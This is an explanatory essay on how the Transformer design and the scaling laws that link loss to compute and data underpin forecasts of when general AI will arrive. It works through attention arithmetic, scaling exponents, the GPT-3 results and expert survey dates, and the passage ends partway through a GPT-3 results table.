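# The Transformer, the scaling of language models, and forecasts of when general AI will arrive

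## What a forecast from scaling has to assume

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In 2017 researchers at Google published a new design for such networks, the Transformer. Over the following years developers trained Transformers on far more computation than any earlier language model had used, and the results kept improving. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can solve open problems in mathematics, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review of the evidence by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours.

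Much of this improvement followed smooth curves, and forecasters have extended the curves to estimate when general AI (often called AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that central estimates from forecasting models of this kind now fall in the 2030s. Whether the growth of language models since 2017 can support such a date depends on several assumptions.

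### Tokens, loss and compute

Before a model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. Given "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.25 to "mat", 0.1 to "floor", and tiny values to thousands of others.

The model calculates these probabilities from its parameters, which are numbers arranged in layers. A modern model has billions of parameters, and training adjusts them in a loop. As 80,000 Hours describes it, the network uses its parameters to turn data into a prediction. The training program then scores the prediction against the real data and changes the parameters in the direction that should make predictions more accurate. The loop runs over trillions of pieces of data. Developers call this stage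 pre-training because other kinds of training come after it.

If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, the negative natural logarithm. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, the same loss as guessing blindly among four equally likely tokens. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at certainty it is zero. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens starts at ln 50,000, about 10.8. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text, usually text that the model did not see in training, and scaling curves track this average. It can never reach zero, since nobody could predict every next word of a text with certainty.

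Compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into training or running a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For pre-training, a standard rule of thumb gives

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and adds 4. Training a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about three and a half days.

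Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens would take a hundred times the compute, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Forecasters count in orders of magnitude because training compute has grown exponentially, by more than fourfold a year since the deep learning era began, according to 80,000 Hours.

### What counts as general AI

A forecaster has to choose what level of these quantities counts as general AI, and the choice depends on the definition. Definitions differ in how many tasks the machine must master, whether manual work counts, which humans it has to match, and whether machines must actually be doing the work or only be able to do it.

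The last difference alone can shift a forecast by a decade. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post of one forecaster's estimates, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. The post gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that point.

Surveys of researchers show a much larger effect. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Its latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 with answers from December 2024. AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor", when machines could take over every occupation. The researchers'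 combined answers give a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2042 and the second by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results.

That gap of 56 years is hard to make sense of. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation ought to come no later than high-level machine intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This would account for the gap nicely, but it doesn't fit the question. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which had the same two milestones, the wording concerned what is feasible and left adoption aside. (The answers in that edition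 were 2047 and 2116, so the gap was wider still.)

AI Impacts asked some participants the task question and others the occupation question, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so the gap between the answers does not show that any individual researcher was inconsistent. The surveyors are unsure why the answers differ so much. Portfolio reports that they think differences in definition and in the form of the questions may explain part of the gap.

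The form of a survey question affects the answers. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecasting group AI Futures Project points to large differences in the 2023 survey between people asked for the probability of a milestone by a certain year and people asked for the year matching a certain probability. The headline forecast also depends on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst must then fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and merge the curves into one, and that both steps take judgement.

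Neither 2042 nor 2098 deserves much weight as a date. Only about 10% of the researchers invited by AI Impacts replied, and people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably underrepresented. The gap between the two dates is more reliable, since respondents have given much later dates for the occupation question in successive editions of the survey.

Researchers can share a definition of AGI and still disagree about whether it has arrived. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. In this small sample, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll.

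### From compute to a date

Suppose that a forecaster has fixed a definition. To get from the growth of compute to a year, the forecast still has to assume five things:

1. Developers can put more compute to use.
2. Loss then falls predictably.
3. Lower loss brings broader abilities.
4. Compute, data and algorithmic progress keep growing.
5. General AI lies at a level that forecasters can estimate and that this route can reach.

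Extra chips help only if the work of training can be divided among them, and a larger network helps only if training can still find good values for its parameters. Language models before 2017 processed text one step at a time, so they could not make full use of many chips at once. The Transformer removed much of this limitation.

A forecast from scaling has to assume that models improve by a predictable amount, not only that they improve. Predicting what a model with a thousand times more compute will be like requires knowing in advance how far the loss falls with each tenfold increase in compute. Loss also covers only part of what companies now use compute for. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. According to 80,000 Hours, this stage was a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and is now the majority. A forecaster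 needs another curve for this stage, linking compute to success on tasks.

A forecast from scaling depends heavily on the step from lower loss to greater abilities. If the average loss falls from 1.39 to 1.20, the typical probability the model gives the right token has risen from 0.25 to 0.30, but we can't tell from that figure whether the model can now write a contract or debug a program. Researchers have to establish the link by observation. 80,000 Hours points to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied questions chosen because language models did poorly on them, where scores rose steadily as training compute grew a thousandfold.

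The abilities must also be broad. The same review gives what its author considers the best case against general AI by 2030. Models may become superhuman at well-defined tasks, such as much of mathematics and coding, but stay poor at ill-defined tasks that run for months and depend on a lot of context. Most knowledge jobs include plenty of ill-defined tasks. If coding is half of an engineer's work and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's total output only about doubles. The review replies that models are improving at messy tasks too, from a lower starting point. A forecast that relies on this reply assumes that the trend will last until models can do the messy tasks.

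Forecasters usually include better algorithms in their estimates of growth. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute needed for a given performance has fallen tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. Training compute has grown fourfold a year, so "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows about twelvefold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 250,000-fold in five years. The review puts the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, at about 300,000-fold, and so expects that a developer could achieve another increase of that size by around 2028.

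Limits on chips, investment and energy could lower the rate, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes, while AI that helps with AI research could raise it. AI may already be providing some of that help. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the research group METR reported in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, though Anthropic redacted the most important data.

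A second step as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is still a statement about inputs. To turn it into a date for general AI, the forecaster needs the level of effective compute at which general AI appears. If *R* is that level, *E* the present level and *g* the factor by which effective compute grows each year, then

years to go = log(*R*/*E*) / log *g*.

At twelvefold growth a year, one order of magnitude takes about eleven months. A forecaster who knows *R* only to within six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million, therefore still gets a window of less than six years. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, the same uncertainty gives a window of 34 years. A forecast can thus look precise even when its author knows very little about what general AI requires, but that precision depends heavily on the fast growth continuing.

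The level is hard to estimate whichever quantity one extends. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* starts with revenue of about $20 billion a year for the leading AI companies in late 2025, applies growth of 4.1-fold a year, and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It adds that nobody knows which level of revenue would count as AGI. 80,000 Hours treats $10 trillion as probably close to it, which the same trend would reach more than a year and a half sooner. Earlier forecasters used the human brain to estimate *R*. The AI Futures Project prefers to extend the measured trend in the length of coding tasks that models can complete, but it still has to guess which length would amount to automating all of a company's coding.

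The formula also assumes that *R* exists, meaning that some amount of compute would be enough with methods like today's. Errors about growth make a date too early or too late, but if scaled-up language models lack something that no amount of compute supplies, there is no date to calculate. They could lack, for example, the ability to learn continually from experience or to learn from few examples. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers thought general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they are enough.

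Someone who believes a breakthrough is needed can still forecast from trends. 80,000 Hours argues that researchers have found a new source of progress every one or two years, just as an old one was running out, and a deeper advance on the scale of the Transformer about once a decade. On that view, extrapolating the trend already accounts for future inventions. This is a reasonable reading of the past decade, but two or three deeper advances give little basis for predicting when the next one will come.

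## 2017–2019: the Transformer and why it could be made larger

### One word at a time

Before 2017, most language models and translation systems were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and summarizes the text so far in a list of numbers called its hidden state. At position *t*, it calculates the new hidden state, *h*ₜ, from the previous one, *h*ₜ₋₁, and the new token. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading type, adds learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep and how much to overwrite.

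A recurrent network can't start step 1,000 until step 999 has finished. Developers train most neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, but a single step of a recurrent network often requires too few to use the whole chip. Developers can fill the chip by processing many texts at the same time. But as Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues point out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), memory limits how many long texts fit, so the problem gets worse as texts get longer.

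Processing words in order also weakened the links between distant ones. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a blog post introducing the new design, uses the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to retain "bank" through every word in between until "river" shows which kind of bank it is. That takes only a few steps here but could take hundreds in a longer text, and the more steps a link requires, the harder it is for the network to learn.

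Convolutional networks were a partial solution. They process all positions at once, but each layer combines only nearby words. In the convolutional translation systems of the time, the number of operations needed to connect two words grew with the distance between them.

### How attention works

Attention lets a network draw on any word directly, however far away. Researchers had already added it to recurrent networks. Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, removed the recurrence and built a translation system, the Transformer, on attention alone.

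The Transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the standard version. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query represents what information is relevant to a token, the key represents what information the token contains, and the value is the information it passes on. Training sets the numbers in all three matrices, without anyone specifying what they should mean.

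To update a token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the tokens and takes a weighted average of their values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the formula is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*,

where *d*ₖ is the number of entries in a key. Take the three tokens "the river bank" and suppose that *d*ₖ is 4 and the query for "bank" is (1, 2, 0, 1). The keys and values below are invented for illustration.

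| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, −1, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 0) |
| river | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 10) |
| bank | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (4, 2) |

The third column holds dot products, which are found by multiplying the matching entries of the query and the key and adding the results. For "river" this gives 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4. The softmax then turns the scaled scores into weights that add up to one. It raises *e* to each score, giving 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each by the total, 11.11. The new vector for "bank" is 0.090 × (1, 0) + 0.665 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (4, 2), or about (1.07, 7.14). Most of it comes from "river", which could contribute just as easily from 500 words away.

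The division by √*d*ₖ keeps the scores in a range where training works. If the entries of queries and keys are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*ₖ. Without the division, a typical score with 64 entries would be around 8 or −8, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. Small changes to the parameters would then hardly change the output, so the gradients used in training would be very small.

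Within a layer, no token's update depends on another's, so the chip can calculate them all together as a few large matrix multiplications, the operation it does fastest.

### The rest of the block

A single weighted average blurs together the information it combines. The standard Transformer therefore runs eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices and with keys of 64 entries. It joins the eight results and multiplies them by another learned matrix. Because each head is small, the total computation is close to that of one full-sized head. Vaswani and colleagues found that using one head instead of eight lowered translation quality by 0.9 points, and that using 32 lowered it slightly.

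A feed-forward network follows attention and processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. In this standard layout, the network holds about two-thirds of the parameters in a block of self-attention and feed-forward layers.

The Transformer stacks such blocks. Each part of a block adds its output to its input instead of replacing the input, then rescales the sum to a standard range. These two steps make a deep stack easier to train, because information can pass through a layer even before the layer has learned anything useful.

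This design ignores word order, since shuffling the tokens would leave each weighted average unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position vector to each token's vector, using sine and cosine waves of different lengths. Position vectors that the network learned during training gave nearly identical results.

The full translation system has two stacks of six blocks each. An encoder processes the source sentence, and a decoder produces the translation, using the encoder's output through an extra attention layer. In the decoder, a mask sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so each position can use only the tokens up to that point. The whole correct translation is available during training, so the decoder can predict every token in a single pass without any position having access to the token it must predict. The trained model still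 has to generate text one token at a time, so parallel processing helps only in training and in processing a prompt.

### What the design cost and what it achieved

Vaswani and colleagues compared types of layer by the computation each layer requires, the number of steps that must run one after another, and the longest path a signal must travel between two positions. Here *n* is the number of tokens, *d* the length of each token's vector, *k* the number of neighbouring tokens that a convolution combines, and *r* the size of the neighbourhood when attention is limited to one. The entries show how each quantity grows, leaving out constant factors.

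| Layer | Work per layer | Sequential steps | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | *n*² · *d* | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | *n* · *d*² | *n* | *n* |
| Convolutional | *k* · *n* · *d*² | 1 | logₖ *n* |
| Self-attention, restricted | *r* · *n* · *d* | 1 | *n*/*r* |

Self-attention has the fewest sequential steps and the shortest path between tokens, but its computation grows with the square of the text length, so the Transformer's advantage was clearer for sentences than for books. By these formulas, with vectors of 512 numbers, self-attention does about a tenth as much computation as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, the same amount for 512 tokens, and ten times as much for 5,120.

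The researchers tested the design on two standard translation tasks and scored it by BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how far a machine's translation overlaps with human ones. The larger of their two models reached 28.4 on English–German, against 26.36 for the best earlier system, a combination of several models. On English–French it reached 41.8. (One passage of the paper gives 41.0. Both figures beat every earlier single model, but only 41.8 beats the best earlier combination, which had 41.29.)

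Training the larger model took 3.5 days on eight GPUs, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the researchers' estimate. The best earlier combinations of models had used more than three times as much compute for English–German translation and about fifty times as much for English–French.

The results also gave early signs that larger models would perform better. The smaller model, with 65 million parameters, scored only 38.1 BLEU on English–French, below several older systems. The larger one had 213 million parameters and trained for three times as many steps. In separate tests on English–German, cutting the model from six layers to two lowered its BLEU score by 2.1 points. Increasing it from six to eight made it slightly better at predicting tokens but lowered its score by 0.3, so better prediction did not always bring better translation.

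### GPT, BERT and GPT-2

A translation system learns from pairs of matching sentences, which people have to produce. Vaswani and colleagues had 4.5 million pairs for English–German and 36 million for English–French. Learning to predict text requires only text, which the internet supplies in far larger amounts. The Transformer block works for this task with almost no change.

OpenAI's GPT, released in June 2018, kept only the decoder stack and removed the link to an encoder. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in thousands of unpublished books, then trained it a little further on each specific task, such as answering questions. Google's BERT, released in October 2018, kept only the encoder stack. Google hid about 15% of the tokens in a text and trained BERT to fill them in from the words on both sides. BERT could therefore use a later word, such as "river", to interpret "bank". This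 made it well suited to classifying and interpreting text, but not to writing it.

With GPT-2 in February 2019, OpenAI returned to predicting the next token, using a larger model and more varied data. The training text, WebText, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", a measure of other users' approval. Given only a prompt, GPT-2 could attempt tasks such as summarising or translating, though it often did them badly.

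| Model | Layers | Vector length | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, larger version (2017) | 6 + 6 | 1,024 | 213 million |
| GPT (2018) | 12 | 768 | 117 million |
| BERT, larger version (2018) | 24 | 1,024 | 340 million |
| GPT-2, largest version (2019) | 48 | 1,600 | 1.5 billion |

Developers could enlarge the model mostly by changing the number of layers and the length of the vectors. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the model's parameter count as about 12 × layers × (vector length)², excluding the vectors for the vocabulary and positions. For GPT-2, 12 × 48 × 1,600² comes to 1.47 billion parameters.

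A Transformer's exact shape mattered little. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model with only 6 layers and vectors of 4,288 numbers, and its loss was within 3% of the loss of a model with GPT-2's shape. Developers therefore did not need a new design for each size. The same study fitted formulas for how loss falls with parameters, data and compute, which made the benefit of a larger model easier to predict.

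### How much of the progress came from the design

The Transformer arrived just as companies began to spend much more on training, so models improved because of both the new design and the extra spending. To separate the two effects, researchers estimate a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an older design would need to reach the same performance.

Kaplan and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, using the same training text and a context of 1,024 tokens for both. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the Transformers did, but predicted later ones less accurately. This fits the explanation that LSTMs link distant words only weakly. The Transformer's advantage therefore depends on how much preceding text a test provides.

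*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the gain from the Transformer statistically, using about 230 published language models, 103 of them Transformers. It estimated that the Transformer lowered the reducible part of the loss by 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, that reduction is equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This could be an underestimate, because the analysis did not control for context length.

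In the formula used by Ho and colleagues, the Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so its estimated advantage can grow only slightly with compute. They estimate a 6.6-fold advantage at 10²² FLOP and a 7.2-fold advantage at 10²⁵, which is a thousand times more compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the advantage grows. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text and tuned the learning rate for each design. They estimated that no model could achieve a loss below 1.9, so they subtracted that amount from every loss. To reach a remaining loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much.

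The gap widens because the two curves have different slopes. The fits have the form

loss − 1.9 = *A* · *C*^(−α),

where *C* is compute and *A* is a constant. The exponent α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore removes about 19% of the Transformer's remaining loss above the floor, but only about 14% of the LSTM's. From these exponents, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the compute that the LSTM uses.

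Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. They compare this with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, whose own estimate was 7.2-fold. The 60-fold figure matches an earlier result that Ho and colleagues cite from Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 Transformer performed as well as a 2014 recurrent system at English–French translation with 61 times less compute.

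The experiments are good evidence that the slopes differ, but much weaker evidence for any particular multiple at large scale. The largest model had 29 million parameters, less than half the size of the smaller 2017 Transformer. There is very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. The researchers did check some obvious alternatives, such as a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than a single-layer one.

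Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a combined gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM, at 2023 levels of compute, from all the improvements they studied, including the Transformer. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can lower this total to 485-fold or raise it to 35,860-fold, even when the curve stays fixed at a loss within the range of the experiments.

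### What a change of slope does to a forecast

A forecast made in 2016 by extending the LSTM's curve would have been too pessimistic, and more so with each tenfold increase in compute. But fitting a single trend to 2012–2023 could make forecasts too optimistic, because the trend includes the switch to Transformers, which the field can make only once. In the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch accounts for 72% of the gain in efficiency by 2023, measured in orders of magnitude.

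Their work also shows that a measured rate of progress can depend on the baseline model. Suppose that developers train ever larger Transformers without changing the design. The design's efficiency gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, simply because the models use more compute each year, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays the same.

This undermines a common way of calculating effective compute. The 80,000 Hours estimate, for example, multiplies the growth rates of compute and efficiency as if they were independent. If much of the growth in efficiency comes from running the same design at larger scale, slower growth in compute would also slow growth in efficiency, and would delay the forecast date more than the formula suggests.

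How much the past trend misleads is debatable. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the importance of such improvements as only weak evidence against projecting past progress forward. That caution is partly reasonable, because a future design could steepen the slope again, and slow growth in compute would then matter less.

Ho and colleagues compared the rate of algorithmic progress before and after several cutoff years and found a pronounced speed-up only with the cutoff at the start of 2017. They do not regard this as strong evidence of an acceleration, since other cutoffs showed only slight differences and data from before 2017 are sparse. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, adds that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may be due to better training data.

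The next change of slope may also be hard to spot in advance. The two curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues cross if extended down to about 10¹³ FLOP, well below the range of the fits, and the LSTM performs better below the crossing. A laboratory that tested new designs only at very small scale could therefore reject the one that would perform best at large scale.

### The design in 2026

Language models still use the 2017 Transformer block, with many small changes. Developers now usually rescale the vectors before each part of a block instead of after it, use a smoother function in the feed-forward network, and encode position by rotating the queries and keys. Gundlach and colleagues trained a Transformer without these changes and with an older training schedule. Its scaling exponent was 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version, so the later changes barely affected the exponent.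 A September 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast compares the gains from model recipes and from data since GPT-2. On what it calls a naive reading, better data account for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

Mixture-of-experts layers are a larger change. They replace the single feed-forward network in a block with many, called experts, and a small learned router sends each token to only a few of them. A layer with 64 experts that sends each token to two of them stores the parameters of all 64 but computes with only two for each token. The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens then counts only the parameters that each token uses. The idea is older than the Transformer, and one of the translation systems that Vaswani and colleagues beat in 2017 used it. Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts layers themselves, but estimate from other studies that they roughly halve the compute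 needed.

Developers have also changed attention itself, because its computation grows with the square of the text's length and is now significant. By Kaplan and colleagues' count of operations, attention comparisons over 1,024 tokens add only about 5% to the computation in a model with GPT-2's shape. Over a million tokens, they would require about fifty times as much computation as everything else.

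Several open models therefore use full attention sparingly. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, much like a recurrent network's hidden state, but training can still run in parallel. Other models use sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Some layers in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, use a sliding window that covers only the most recent tokens. Vaswani and colleagues had proposed to investigate a similar restriction.

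Companies do not publish the designs of their leading closed models, but the delay before a model starts to answer gives some indication of them. In September 2026, Epoch AI sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to four models and timed the first token of each reply. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an extra 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds to the delay at 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds at a million, so the delay had a clear quadratic part. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the extra tokens added about 0.13 seconds at either length, so the delay grew almost linearly.

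GPT-5.6 Terra also showed quadratic growth. Claude Opus 5's growth looked close to linear, but its timings were too noisy to be sure. The measurements include queueing and network delays, and they do not show which kind of attention a model uses. Epoch AI later found a strong quadratic part in GPT-6 Astra as well. The quadratic part was 59% smaller in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol.

The difference would matter more for longer texts. If the fitted curves held at ten million tokens, far beyond the range of the measurements, another 10,000 tokens would add 2.2 seconds for GPT-5.6 Sol and still only 0.13 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5. A model whose processing time grows almost linearly could then keep the history of a very long task in its context, while one whose processing time grows quadratically would probably need to store the history elsewhere and retrieve parts of it.

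## 2017–2022: the laws linking loss to compute and data

Developers can usually afford only one training run at the largest scale, so they have to predict its result from smaller runs. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers found formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the compute used. The formulas still predicted loss well as models grew, but the first recommendations based on them allocated too much compute to model size and too little to training data.

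### Learning curves before the Transformer took over

In December 2017, when many language systems were still recurrent networks, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which measured how a network's errors fall as its training set grows. They tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they took samples of the training data, starting at about 0.1% of the whole and roughly doubling each time. For each sample they searched for the network size that made the fewest errors on new data. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

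In all four fields, the error followed a power law,

error = *a* · *m*^(−β),

where *m* is the number of training examples and *a* and β are constants. Under a power law, multiplying the data by a fixed factor always multiplies the error by a fixed factor, so the curve is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. The exponent β sets the steepness of the line. In translation, with LSTMs that grew along with the data, β was 0.128. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by about 8.5%, and ten times the data cut it by about a quarter.

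Theory had suggested that β would be 0.5 or 1. Hestness and colleagues found values between 0.07 and 0.35, which no theory explained. Halving the error takes four times the data when β is 0.5, but about 20,000 times the data when β is 0.07.

Error cannot keep falling as a power law forever. A network trained on very little data does no better than guessing, and as the data grows, its error approaches the irreducible error, which even a perfect predictor would make because the examples are partly unpredictable. If the network's size is fixed, its error levels off earlier, when the network runs out of capacity. The Baidu researchers trained translation networks of 17 million and 48 million parameters, and a power law plus a constant fitted both learning curves to within 0.6%.

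In these tests, better designs moved the line down without making it steeper, so each brought a one-off gain. This is not a general rule, since Gundlach and colleagues later found different slopes for LSTMs and Transformers when they plotted loss against compute. The Baidu group also found that the best network size grew more slowly than the data, and researchers disagreed about how to balance the two for the next five years.

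### Three laws for the Transformer

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, did a similar study of Transformers but varied many more factors. They used WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text with about 23 billion tokens, and kept 660 million for testing. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary and positions. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Most runs lasted 250,000 updates of about half a million tokens each, or roughly 130 billion tokens counting repeats.

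They found a separate power law for parameters (*N*), training tokens (*D*) and compute (*C*). Each law describes the loss when the other quantities are not holding the model back:

*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

*L*(*D*) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095

*L*(*C*) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050

The last law measures compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each) and assumes that the developer divides it optimally between model size and data. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens, so they have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how much a larger model improves.

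| What increases | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase that halves the loss | Range of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% lower | about 9,100-fold | six orders of magnitude |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% lower | about 1,500-fold | more than two |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% lower | about a million-fold | eight |

Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050) = 0.891, a fall of about 11%. Starting from a loss of 3, ten times the compute gives 2.67, a hundred times gives 2.38 and a thousand times gives 2.12. Each step uses ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less. Halving the loss requires 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, times as much compute.

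Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text that they had not used for training. The loss on this text was higher than on WebText2, the collection of web pages they had trained on, but the two fell in parallel. However, they had no solid theory of why the laws held, and warned that this made it hard to know when to rely on the laws.

### The advice to favour larger models

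Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token. They therefore estimated that the best use of a fixed budget is to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that the best number of parameters grows as *C*^0.73 and the best number of tokens as *C*^0.27, where *C* is the compute used for training. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.4 times larger but train on only 1.9 times as much text. With a thousand times the compute, it should be about 155 times larger and train on 6.5 times as much text.

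"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that the most compute-efficient point to stop training was when the loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. The paper assumed that researchers typically continued until the loss was within about 2% of that level. Compared with that practice, training a model 2.7 times larger and stopping early would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data".

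Their laws could not all hold at larger scales, though. If tokens grow only as *C*^0.27, the loss can fall no faster than *C*^(−0.026) under the data law, since 0.095 × 0.27 is about 0.026. Under the compute law, it falls as *C*^(−0.050), almost twice as steeply on a logarithmic chart. At some point, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

Kaplan and colleagues put this point at roughly 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7, though small errors in the exponents could move these numbers by an order of magnitude either way. They thought the point was still many orders of magnitude away. They concluded that the laws must fail there or earlier, and speculated that 1.7 might be close to the irreducible loss of natural language.

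### GPT-3 as a test

In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from WebText2, books and Wikipedia. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives a training compute of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. This is roughly a third of the compute at which the scaling laws for compute and data were predicted to contradict each other.

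The researchers trained eight models on the same number of tokens, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and added six much smaller ones to extend the curve to smaller scales. The loss kept following the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. This is stronger evidence than the original fit because the law predates the large model.

GPT-3 was also much better than earlier models at learning from examples in its prompt. A user could write a few English words with their French translations, add one more English word, and let the model continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. The prompt could hold up to 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples.

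| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
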